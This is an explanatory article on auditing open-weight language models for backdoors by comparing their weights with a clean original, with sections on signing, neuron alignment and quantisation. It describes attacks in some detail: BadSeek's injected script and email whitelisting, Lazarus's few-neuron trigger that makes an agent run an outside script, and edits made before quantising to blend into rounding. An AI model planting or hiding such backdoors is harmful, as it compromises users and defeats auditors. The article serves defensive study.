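# Comparing model weights to find a backdoor: what a difference shows, and when quantisation or optimisation can explain it away

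## The check and the three objections to it

A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Developers of open-weight models publish these weights as files that anyone can download, run and modify, so people often get a model from someone other than the organisation that first trained it. Anyone who handled the files along the way could have altered them. An obvious check is to download a clean copy of the original, subtract its weights from those of the copy being checked, and look at the differences. This takes little effort and doesn't require guessing what an intruder might have wanted. But in early 2025, a programmer who had tampered with a model as a demonstration gave three reasons to doubt that the check would reveal much.

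### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, describes weights as the learnable parameters that transform a model's input into its output. Training sets their values. The weights form matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, arranged in layers. Each layer transforms a numerical representation of the text so far and passes the result to the next. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment, normally in one or more files.

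Most people fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines fine-tuning as adapting an already trained model to a particular task or domain through further training. The model being fine-tuned is called the base model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of one base model, Llama-2 7B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025.

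Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that needs fewer resources, leaves the original matrices alone and learns a correction to each chosen matrix in the form of a product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, an unrestricted correction has 16 million entries, while a LoRA correction can be built from a 4,000 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,000 matrix, which together have 64,000. The maker can distribute the correction as a separate file. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that this gives an inspector a distinct component to examine or remove. The maker can also add the correction into the original matrices, which leaves no separate component to detach.

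### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a condition its maker chose, called the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model answers "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests that it might be Quito. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the same model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Khilar's models answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the backdoor, so a user who never types the phrase has no reason to suspect anything.

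Backdoors vary in both their triggers and their hidden behaviour. For their tests in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built backdoors with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. Some produce a fixed reply, some insert a chosen subject into otherwise normal answers, and some make the model comply with harmful requests. According to NIST, a good trigger needs to be rare in normal use, since otherwise people would notice the behaviour.

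The rarity of the trigger phrase also makes testing by conversation weak. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six billion billion sequences of that length. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's avoids this search, because an edit to the weights is present even if no one has found the phrase that activates it.

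### The weight difference

Call the model under examination the suspect, and the model that serves as the standard of comparison, trusted to be clean, the reference. For any one matrix, the weight difference is the suspect's version minus the reference's version, entry by entry:

ΔW = W − W_ref

When the reference is the base model, ΔW is exactly what the fine-tune did to that matrix, as Khilar puts it. For a 2×2 matrix, the whole calculation fits in a table.

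| Entry | Reference | Suspect | ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Row 1, column 2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Row 2, column 2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |

Only the second row changed. This ΔW also has the form that LoRA imposes, since it equals the column (0, 1) multiplied by the row (0.03, −0.06).

A matrix acts on an input by multiplying it, so the change in output for an input *a* is ΔW times *a*. Zhong and Raghunathan build their method on this relation. For the input (2, 1), the second output changes by 0.03 × 2 − 0.06 × 1, which is zero, so the two models agree. For the input (1, −2), the same edit changes it by 0.03 + 0.12, or 0.15. Real models have thousands of dimensions and non-linear steps between the matrices, so an edit can be limited to a far narrower set of inputs than in this example. A model can therefore match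 its original on every prompt in a test set while its weights plainly differ.

### Three questions

Suspected tampering with a model raises three separate questions: whether anyone changed the weights, what the change does, and whether whoever made it intended the harm.

Subtraction shows only whether the suspect's weights differ from the reference's. If every entry of every ΔW is zero, the two models have identical weights, which is reassuring only if the reference is clean. Tanveer makes the same point about checksums, the short digital fingerprints that publishers post beside their files. A matching checksum is evidence that the file is the expected one, but if the checksum came from the same source as a malicious file, the match is no evidence of benign behaviour.

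Non-zero entries in the difference show that the weights changed and where, but harmless fine-tunes produce them too. A conditional response is not suspicious in itself either. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues observe that an ordinary model given the words "Respond Spanish:" and some text will answer in Spanish, which is mechanically close to a backdoor because an input switches on a behaviour. The difference is that this behaviour is harmless and expected. They say a model contains a near-infinite number of such switches, so a search for arbitrary ones would mostly turn up false alarms.

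Subtracting one model's weights from another's shows even less about intent, although the usual definitions of a backdoor depend on it. *Backdoors*, a 2018 paper by Thomas and Francillon about conventional software and hardware, defines a backdoor as an intentional construct that the implementer knows about and the user does not. It sorts suspicious findings into three classes. An intentional backdoor has an explicit path from trigger to effect, such as a hard-coded password. An accidental vulnerability is a bug with no evidence of design behind it. A deniable backdoor looks like a bug, but there are non-technical grounds for thinking that someone planted it. Thomas and Francillon conclude that nobody can tell a deniable backdoor from an accident on technical grounds alone. Comparing successive versions of a program helps by showing when the construct appeared, so that an analyst can ask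 whether there was a legitimate reason for the change. The answer still depends on human judgement and is not proof.

Weights make this harder because a matrix contains no line of code that compares a password with a string. When Microsoft announced its own research on backdoor detection in February 2026, it wrote that benign failures in a model's production could also cause backdoor-like behaviour. Tanveer therefore treats a highlighted change in the weights as a reason to look more closely at that spot, not as proof of malice.

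### The BadSeek demonstration

BadSeek made "just diff the weights" a topic of argument. A programmer writing as sshh12 (2025) released it in February 2025 and described it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, to challenge the widespread belief that an open-weight model is safe if you run it on your own machine. The name alludes to DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model then in the news, but BadSeek is a nearly identical copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding assistant from Alibaba. According to sshh12's model card, *Backdoored Model*, it has 7.62 billion weights in a 16-bit number format, or about 15 gigabytes.

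When BadSeek is asked for a web page under certain system prompts (instructions that an application's developer places ahead of the user's text), it adds a script from its author's domain. When it is asked to screen email, it marks messages from that domain as safe, however malicious they are. The backdoor changes only the first decoder layer. Making the change took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single A6000 graphics card. In the forum announcement, *Show HN*, sshh12 stressed that the model has no additional parameters and needs no change to the code that runs it, so its files have the same structure as the original's.

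The backdoor was imperfectly disguised. One forum reader who asked for a simple login form got the planted script with a remark that it was there "as per your requirement", although the reader had not asked for it. Another tried sshh12's own example prompts and saw no trace of the backdoor. sshh12 did not think better testing would solve the problem, because a backdoor can respond to one specific system prompt and stay inactive under any number of others. Asking BadSeek to state its instructions does expose the backdoor, but sshh12 considered that weakness trivial to train away. Reviewers might catch a foreign script in the code and still miss a one-character error in the name of a software package, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary model mistake.

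Comparing BadSeek with the public Qwen original makes it easy to tell whether anyone changed the weights. According to its author, the two models differ only in the first layer, so subtraction shows both that the weights were changed and where. BadSeek's output also includes a script from the author's own domain, which hardly looks like an accident, but this evidence of intent doesn't come from ΔW.

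### The objections

sshh12 listed weight comparison among the "(unlikely)" mitigations and raised three objections to it.

The first objection is that the difference is unreadable. The author plotted the difference between a normal model and a backdoored one to show how little a person can learn from it, and wrote that working out from the weights alone what had changed was "as far as I know currently impossible". NIST similarly warned in March 2025 that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights the way they can often audit open-source software. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared the demonstration in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025), and a reader replied that weights are a model's machine code, not its source code.

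The plot is weak evidence, though. It shows that a person cannot read raw differences by eye, but it doesn't show what a calculation might extract from them. The objection is a judgement from early 2025, which its author hedged, and later work has tested it. Zhong and Raghunathan (August 2025), Khilar (November 2026), and Petrowitsch and colleagues (November 2026) all recovered information about planted behaviours or their triggers from weight differences, though the two 2026 papers also describe ways to defeat their methods.

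If the weights differ, a bad actor could claim to have made small improvements, or merely to have quantised the model and introduced some rounding errors. Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 32, by rounding each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. It saves memory and computation, and is a routine step in preparing models for small devices.

Saying that the weights were changed to improve the model is a much better excuse than saying they were quantised. Quantisation follows a definite recipe, so anyone who has the original weights can repeat it and check whether the result matches the suspect model. A claim of improvement can't be checked this way, because nearly every honest fine-tune is an attempt at improvement and doesn't have to produce any particular pattern in the weights. The claim concedes that the weights were changed and disputes only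 the purpose.

The remaining objection is that there may be no clean copy to compare against, because the group that trained the model may have published only the backdoored version. Whether a clean copy is available depends on who planted the backdoor. When someone alters a popular model and uploads the result, as sshh12 did, the original is still public, as it is for the thousands of Llama and Qwen fine-tunes on Hugging Face. But a developer who plants a backdoor before the first release leaves no clean public version. That is close to the scenario that worried sshh12 most, in which a state secretly works with a large technology company, or infiltrates a hosting site, to release backdoored weights under a popular model's name.

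### What the auditor holds

Researchers in this field mostly assume that the auditor has full access to the suspect model's weights and very little else. Petrowitsch and colleagues also give the auditor the base model's weights, and assume that the base model was benign before the fine-tune. Their auditor does not know the trigger or the hidden behaviour and has none of the poisoned training data. Khilar adds a few clean fine-tunes of the same base (five are enough) to show what ordinary differences look like, but does not allow the auditor to run the suspect at all, because it is untrusted software.

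Missing training data is a realistic assumption. Hughes and colleagues note that an attacker can delete the offending examples after training, and that an outside auditor would often have no access to the data anyway. They disagree with the others about the hidden behaviour, arguing that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal, because such a backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. This argument is persuasive for an auditor who can only observe the model's behaviour, but less so for one who also has a clean reference, because the edit is present in ΔW even while the backdoor is dormant. An auditor without a reference has to work from the suspect model's weights and behaviour.

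## Getting a trustworthy original and computing the difference

The difference between two models' weights is meaningful only if the reference is what its publisher released and the weights correspond entry by entry. An auditor therefore obtains the publisher's release, checks its file hashes and any signature, confirms that the two models have the same architecture and tokenizer, and converts both to the same number format before subtracting matrix by matrix.

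### Obtaining the publisher's release

An upload that looks official may not come from the publisher. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers on Hugging Face have imitated the names of reputable organisations and well-known models. Even the publisher's real account may contain files uploaded by an attacker. The paper cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could let an attacker upload files under someone else's name.

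The auditor also has to choose a safe file format. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* relays F5 Labs' warning that Pickle, a common format for model files, can run arbitrary code when someone loads an untrusted file. Safetensors avoids this danger because it stores only the numbers and a description of their layout.

Once both sets of files are on disk, the auditor computes their hashes, the checksums mentioned earlier. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. If every file of the suspect has the same hash as its counterpart in the publisher's release, the two models are identical and the auditor doesn't need to subtract them. A mismatch doesn't prove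 that the weights differ, because saving the same weights again, split into a different number of files, also produces new hashes. The auditor has to subtract the weights to tell that case from a real edit.

### What a signature adds

A hash is only as trustworthy as its source, so publishers can add a digital signature. The publisher signs the hash with a private key that only the publisher holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

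The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a small file that is distributed with the model and contains a manifest and a signature. The manifest lists the model's files (weights, configuration, tokenizer and so on) with the hash of each, and the single signature covers the whole list. To verify a model, the recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest.

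The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends the same design. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that signing files separately would make it easier for the parts of a model to become mismatched. For very large models, the publisher can hash portions of a file to save time. CoSAI advises recipients to verify the signature right after downloading and ideally again just before loading the model into memory, since someone could alter the files in between.

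A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files. The auditor also has to know whose key it is, because the OpenSSF format accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, which anyone can create, as well as company certificates and identities confirmed through Sigstore, a public signing service. In CoSAI's process, recipients therefore decide whether they trust the signer's identity before they check the signature.

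Even a trusted signer can sign a backdoored model. CoSAI treats a signature as a claim by a named party, for example that a model has a certain hash or that a certain process produced it. The signature prevents anyone from altering the claim, but whether the claim is true still depends on that party. CoSAI also warns that a malicious insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible for that reason. If an insider alters the weights before the first signature, the altered model will still be properly signed. An auditor who verifies the signature on a reference model therefore knows that it is the model that was signed, but still has to assume that it has no backdoor.

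Most auditors will not find a signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's signing option. They propose recording model signatures in Sigstore's public log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them. Users could then confirm that they received the same version as everyone else, and publishers could watch the log for signatures they never made. Without such a log, an auditor can get part of the benefit by comparing hashes with people who downloaded the model earlier or from another site. If the hashes match, a targeted or recent substitution is unlikely.

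In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance advising organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". According to Help Net Security, it recommends using signatures to confirm that the received file matches the published one, and recording the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk, because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". The same order matters when comparing weights, because a difference computed against the wrong original describes the wrong edit. If an intruder has replaced the public copy with the backdoored model, the comparison will show no difference.

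### Lining the two models up

A configuration file gives a model's number of layers, the width of each and the size of its vocabulary. Every matrix in the suspect should have a counterpart in the reference with the same name and shape. If the maker does not name the base model, the auditor can usually work it out. The trading firm Jane Street did not name the base models in its 2026 backdoor-hunting contest, but contestants identified them from the configuration files and the size of the weight differences, according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an account by one of them. The difference is small when the base is right, but larger than the weights of either model when the base is an unrelated model of the same shape.

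The comparison has to cover everything in the file, including unfamiliar components. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. They changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters, and an auditor who subtracted only the usual matrices would have missed the changes.

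The tokenizer, which converts text into numbered tokens, must be the same for both models because the numbering determines which row of the vocabulary matrices belongs to which token. If token 5,000 is "river" in one model and "seven" in the other, subtracting row 5,000 compares unrelated words. A fine-tune that adds tokens adds rows with no counterpart in the original, and the auditor has to examine those separately. Changing the tokenizer can alter a model's behaviour even when the weights are unchanged, which is a good reason to include it in the signed manifest.

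Models usually store weights in one of two 16-bit formats, float16 or bfloat16. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every value of either format exactly, so converting both models to 32 bits before subtracting loses nothing. Converting to a less precise format can erase evidence of an edit. Between 0.5 and 1, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart, so an edit of 0.001 to a float16 weight in that range can disappear in conversion to bfloat16.

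Models stored in 8 or 4 bits must be expanded before they are compared, because the file contains short codes and scale factors that a program multiplies to recover approximate weights. If the suspect is in 4 bits and the reference is in 16, ΔW will contain rounding error as well as any edit. The original can also be a low-bit file. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b comes in a 4-bit format, and Tanveer had to expand it to bfloat16 before experimenting on it. The right reference for a copy of that model is the 4-bit release.

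### Summarising billions of differences

The subtraction produces as many numbers as the model has weights, so auditors reduce each matrix to a few summaries. The earlier 2×2 example, in which only the second row changed, illustrates the main ones. The norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Summary | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
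| Share of changed values | Non-zero entries of ΔW ÷ all entries | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Relative norm | ‖ΔW‖ ÷ ‖W_ref‖ | 0.067 ÷ 0.970, or about 7% |
| Rank | Number of independent directions in ΔW | 1 |

The share of changed values separates narrow edits from broad ones such as full fine-tuning. A LoRA update, once merged into the weights, changes most entries in the chosen matrices and leaves the other matrices unchanged. Direct editing can change far fewer entries. Tanveer edited a copy of Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, so that it produced a fixed marker in response to a trigger. The copy differs from the original in about 5,600 entries, or 0.0002% of the total.

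Tanveer also compared the outputs of the two Phi-2 models on eight fixed prompts. Both models ranked the same token first at every position tested, and their next-token probabilities were nearly identical. For comparison, Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on the same harmless data with different random seeds, and those two copies differed about 3,770 times as much by the same measure. The ratio is only a rough guide because Phi-2 and GPT-2 are different models. The edit barely changed the outputs, but it appears as a large outlier in the weights.

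The relative norm is the size of the change divided by the size of the original weights. Auditors compute it for each matrix and plot it by layer to see where the edit is concentrated. But averaging over a large matrix can hide a large change to a few weights, so it helps to compute the same ratio for each row and column. In the example, the relative norm is zero for the first row and about 8% for the second.

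The rank of the difference between two weight matrices is the number of independent directions in which the weights changed. A LoRA correction built from matrices 8 numbers wide has a rank of at most 8, however large the matrix it modifies. Rounding the merged weights to 16 bits adds a little noise in every direction, so counting every direction would give a rank that is much too high. Auditors instead use the singular values, which measure the strength of each direction, to calculate what share of the squared norm comes from the strongest few. A large share means the change is approximately low-rank, which suggests that someone used LoRA or a similar method. Harmless fine-tunes often use LoRA too, so a low rank is weak evidence of the change's purpose.

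### Reordered hidden units

All of these summaries assume that row 12 of the suspect corresponds to row 12 of the reference. It may not, even if the two models behave identically. Besides attention, which moves information between positions in the text, each layer of a typical language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP consists of thousands of hidden units, or neurons. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, write its output as a sum over them:

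MLP(h) = a₁(h)·w₁ + a₂(h)·w₂ + … + a_N(h)·w_N

Here *h* is the vector that enters the MLP, aₙ(h) is how strongly neuron *n* responds to it, and wₙ is the vector the neuron adds to the output. The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, so anyone can shuffle the neurons, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights together, and the model will compute the same function apart from tiny rounding effects.

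However, the subtraction now compares each neuron with a different one. Suppose a layer has two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping them gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the differences are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every entry has changed, and the relative norm of the difference is √2, or about 141%. Large matrices behave similarly because the incoming weight vectors of two different neurons are usually nearly orthogonal. A harmless reordering of neurons therefore produces a far larger ΔW than ordinary fine-tuning does, and it could mask a real edit.

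If the suspect's neurons have been reordered, the auditor can match them to the reference's before subtracting. The auditor compares the direction of each suspect neuron's weights with that of every neuron in the same layer of the reference. In a lightly modified copy, a neuron's weights point in almost the same direction as its true partner's and show little similarity to the others'. Where the match is unclear, a standard assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. The auditor then puts the suspect's neurons back in the reference's order and subtracts. A layer with 12,000 neurons requires 144 million comparisons, which is a small job for a computer.

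Matching also helps to locate an edit. If someone shuffled a layer's neurons and rewrote a few of them, nearly all will have an exact match in the original, and the rewritten ones will be left unmatched. If few neurons have a good match anywhere in the model, the declared base is probably wrong, or later training has changed the model too much for its neurons to be matched.

Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, can also be in a different order, and some conversion tools rearrange rows of the attention matrices because different programs expect different layouts. A large difference throughout the model is therefore a reason to check that the weights are matched up correctly before suspecting tampering.

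### Lazarus: a handful of neurons

In November 2026 Zeng and colleagues showed how small a harmful edit can be. Their method, Lazarus, repurposes neurons that are almost inactive on normal input so that the model issues an attacker's command when a trigger appears. They tested it on models used as agents, where software carries out the commands the model writes.

In the main test, they changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last MLP of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with eight billion parameters. The altered model predicted the planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the harmless ones. A separate demonstration used ten neurons. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes how the agent worked normally on a server for three turns, got a "connection refused" error, and then told the terminal to download and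 run an outside script.

Lazarus changes no other parameter or file, so subtracting the original gives zero everywhere except in the weights of those few neurons, roughly 0.001% of the model. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the paper, said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that reliable detection requires comparison with the original, unmodified weights. The paper's detection rates are for scanners that work without the original. The best feature-based scanner caught 91.4% of altered test models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If the copy is otherwise unmodified, an auditor with the true original avoids this trade-off between missed backdoors and false alarms, because any non-zero difference disproves the claim that nobody changed the model.

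A small edit is harder to find inside a genuine fine-tune, where nearly every entry of ΔW may be non-zero. Zeng and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, while a backdoor changes the weight vectors of a few neurons by a lot. Layer averages would not reveal this difference. If all 12,000 neurons had weights of similar size and an intruder changed seven of them by as much as their own norm, the relative norm of the change across the whole layer would be about 2.4%. A fine-tune that shifted every neuron by 2.4% would give the same figure. Computing the relative norm for each neuron would distinguish the two, because the intruder's seven neurons would be at 100% and the rest near zero.

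A few very large changes deserve attention, but a broad and even difference does not rule out a backdoor, because many backdoors come from ordinary training. BadSeek's author, for example, trained a whole layer. An opponent who knows this rule may also design around it. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objected that catching experimental modifications does not show that a scanner can reliably detect those made by someone trying to evade it. Kirkwood was discussing Microsoft's proposal to use AI agents as auditors, but the objection applies equally to a threshold on neuron norms.

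### The Jane Street contest

A contest Jane Street opened in February 2026 shows how far an auditor can get with a known base model and an obvious difference. Contestants had to find the trigger and hidden behaviour of each of four models: a small warm-up model made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and three large ones made from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They could download the weights of all four. Since few people could run the large models themselves, contestants could also use a service that returned those models' answers and internal activations.

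Subtracting the original weights quickly showed where the models had been changed, but not what the trigger was. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* independently report that only the MLP matrices differed from Qwen's in the warm-up model, and that only three kinds of attention matrix differed from DeepSeek's in the large models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* also reports that a single direction dominated the change in the warm-up model, which suggested a targeted edit made with something like LoRA.

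To find the warm-up model's behaviour, both sets of contestants exaggerated the edit by multiplying ΔW by a factor, then added it to the base model and ran the result. At a factor of about five, the first contestant's model began to output the golden ratio in English words without any trigger. At ten it produced gibberish. The contestant guessed that the trigger involved mathematics and found by trial that questions about pi worked. The team's automated search for inputs that would produce the golden ratio also found short strings containing "pi".

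*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the answers Jane Street later published. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and about 15 people found the backdoor. They had some luck, because the trigger was broader than Jane Street intended and any mention of pi often set it off. With a narrower trigger, contestants who had recovered the golden ratio could easily have missed what set the backdoor off, even though they would have known what the model did.

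Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1. The trigger is a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, a grid puzzle with simple rules, drawn with the characters "O" and ".". The model responds by computing the board's next state. The first contestant found this from the weights, after a month of prompting and studying activations had failed. They translated the strongest directions of ΔW into vocabulary items, noticed that "O" and ".O" recurred in layers 3 to 5, and gave the lists to Google's Gemini, which suggested the game. A test with a small grid confirmed it, and model 2 did not respond to that grid in the same way.

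The team of two applied a similar technique to the same model and reached a different conclusion. In layers 36 to 59 they found words about clean energy and the climate. Exaggerating parts of the edit led them to propose that the hidden behaviour was endless repetition of "ODE", which does not match the official answer. Their precautions included checking that their search could not find reliable triggers for the same outputs in the original DeepSeek model. These precautions made them more confident in a wrong answer, although they said they were less sure of it than of their result for model 3.

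Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3. The size of the edit did not predict how hard a backdoor was to identify. The team measured changes in model 2 that were about half as large as those in model 1, and changes in model 3 that were larger than either. For model 3, three methods pointed to the token "REF", and the team had prompts that reliably sent the model into endless loops, but they still could not say whether they had found the planted behaviour. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, March 2026) claimed to have solved all three large models, but Jane Street's count contradicts this.

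It was easy to find where these models had changed, but most people who tried to find out why failed. Prompting the models without using the weights was no more reliable. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that model 1 wrote a less secure password check when its system prompt gave the current year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, but not 2026. The effect was repeatable and looked very much like a backdoor, but it was unrelated to the one Jane Street had planted.

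## Testing the claim that the difference is only quantisation

If a suspect model differs from the original only by quantisation, the differences between their weights should stay within a maximum size and follow a recognisable pattern. For the simplest quantisers, repeating the rounding on the original should reproduce the suspect exactly. Quantisation is harder to rule out as the full explanation when the quantiser depends on sample data or on settings that its user didn't publish, as is the case for many popular quantised models.

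### The arithmetic of rounding

If neighbouring points on the quantisation grid are a distance *s* apart (the rounding step), a weight *w* becomes

q = s · round(w/s)

The file stores each weight *w* as a whole number, round(*w*/*s*), called the code, and also stores the scale *s*. Suppose *s* is 0.008 and a weight is 0.0213. Dividing gives 2.66, which rounds to 3, so the quantised weight is 3 × 0.008 = 0.024 and the error is 0.0027.

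Rounding a weight to the nearest grid point changes it by at most s/2, where s is the step between points. If the weights are spread evenly between the grid points, every error from −s/2 to s/2 is equally likely, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is s/√12, or about 0.29 of a step.

A 4-bit grid has at most 16 points, and an 8-bit grid has at most 256. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) set the step by dividing the largest weight by 8 at 4 bits and by 128 at 8 bits, which makes the 4-bit step 16 times as large. One unusually large weight therefore coarsens the grid for every weight that shares its scale. To limit this effect, quantisers usually give each row, or each group of perhaps 128 weights, its own scale. Many also store an offset for each group, which shifts the grid up or down.

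### What honest rounding looks like

Quantisation rounds every weight to a grid of allowed values. A group of 128 weights quantised to 4 bits contains at most 16 different values, while 128 ordinary 16-bit weights contain many more. This limit remains when the file is expanded back to 16 bits, because weights with the same code in a group expand to the same number.

If quantisation is the only difference, each quantised weight also has to be within half a step of its original value. The changes have to appear in every matrix that the scheme covers, because hardly any of the original weights lie exactly on the grid.

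Honest quantisation can produce errors above s/2, because some quantisers clip the largest weights. Most quantisers also leave a few parts of the model unchanged. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, follow the common practice of quantising the large matrices and keeping the embeddings and normalisation layers at full precision. An auditor therefore needs to know which parts the maker claims to have quantised.

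Quantisation is a poor explanation for the difference between BadSeek and the original model, although sshh12 suggested it. Only the first layer differs, whereas quantising the whole model would have changed every layer. BadSeek's 16-bit files are also no smaller than the original's, so rounding the weights would have had no obvious purpose. If its maker claimed to have rounded only the first layer and then converted it back to 16 bits, an auditor could test the claim by counting the distinct values in each group of weights in that layer. Rounding would leave only a handful per group, a pattern that ordinary training would not be expected to produce. The auditor would not need to know anything about the backdoor to do this.

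The limit on rounding errors also exposes edits like Lazarus, which change a few neurons by a large amount. At 4 bits, the limit of half a step is often around a fifth of the size of a typical weight. If an intruder changes a neuron's weights by as much as their own norm, most of the weights will change by well over the limit.

Passing these checks proves much less than failing them, because an intruder can edit the model before quantising it. All the values will then be on a grid and every layer will have changed. Some errors will exceed half a step, but by no more than the size of the edit, and an auditor who doesn't know the exact scale could easily mistake the excess for imprecision.

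### Rounding can change more than tampering does

The size of a change in the weights does not reliably distinguish tampering from rounding, as a calculated example shows. The example uses an imaginary matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The weights follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. Real weights are less regular.

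In a group of 128 such weights, the largest is typically about 2.8 times the spread, or 0.057. A 4-bit grid with seven steps on either side of zero has a step of 0.057/7, or 0.0081. The typical error is 0.0081/√12, or 0.0023, which is nearly 12% of the spread of the weights. The same calculation for 8 bits uses one scale for each row of 4,096 weights. In bfloat16 the step depends on the size of the weight, so the table gives the step for a typical weight.

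| Storage format | Rounding step | Typical error | Error relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, groups of 128 | 0.0081 | 0.0023 | 11.7% |
| 8-bit, one scale per row | 0.00060 | 0.00017 | 0.9% |
| bfloat16 | 0.00012 near a weight of 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.17% |

The last column is also the relative norm of ΔW that an auditor would measure if the suspect were an honestly rounded copy of an unrounded original.

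Fine-tuning can change weights far less than rounding does. In Khilar's small models, a clean fine-tune changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of the norm of the base weights. By the figures in the table, 4-bit rounding changes them more than 100 times as much, 8-bit rounding about ten times as much, and even bfloat16 rounding slightly more.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, found the same imbalance in DeepSeek-V3, a very large model. They fine-tuned it to talk in a distinctive style, then rounded its weights to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, to compare the fine-tuning change before rounding with the difference between the rounded model and the base. Simple rounding gave 0.24 or 0.26, depending on how many weights shared a scale. If the rounding error is unrelated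 to the fine-tuning change, a cosine similarity of 0.24 means that the error is about four times as large as that change.

The rounded models kept much of the new style, scoring 1.08 and 1.32 out of 2 for it, compared with 1.71 before rounding and 0.22 for the base model. A learned behaviour can therefore survive even when most of ΔW is rounding error. An auditor who sees a 12% difference and concludes that it is "about right for 4 bits" has ruled out very little, because a fine-tune a hundred times smaller than that difference would not noticeably change the figure.

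### The requantisation test

The requantisation test removes rounding error from the comparison. The auditor quantises the clean reference by the method that the suspect model's maker declared, then compares the two quantised models code by code and scale by scale. If the maker did nothing except quantise, every value matches, because both models result from the same arithmetic on the same numbers. For the imaginary matrix, 4-bit rounding alone changes nearly all 16.8 million weights relative to the original, but produces zero mismatches in this test.

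Suppose someone made a small edit before quantising, adding a random amount to every weight so that the norm of the edit is 0.1% of the norm of the matrix. The average change to a weight is 0.000016, about one five-hundredth of a step. Most weights still round to the same grid point, because a weight gets a new code only if the edit carries it past the midpoint between two grid points. In the earlier example with a step of 0.008, lowering the weight from 0.0213 to 0.0203 changes nothing, because both round to 0.024, but lowering it to 0.0199 makes it round to 0.016.

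The chance that a weight crosses a midpoint is roughly the size of the change divided by the step. Here that is 0.000016/0.0081, or 0.2%, so about 34,000 of the 16.8 million codes move, each by one step. This count assumes that the grid stays fixed, but the edit also changes the largest weight in most groups, so some of the scales will differ too. The edit was too small to see next to a 12% rounding error, but in this comparison an unedited model would show no differences at all.

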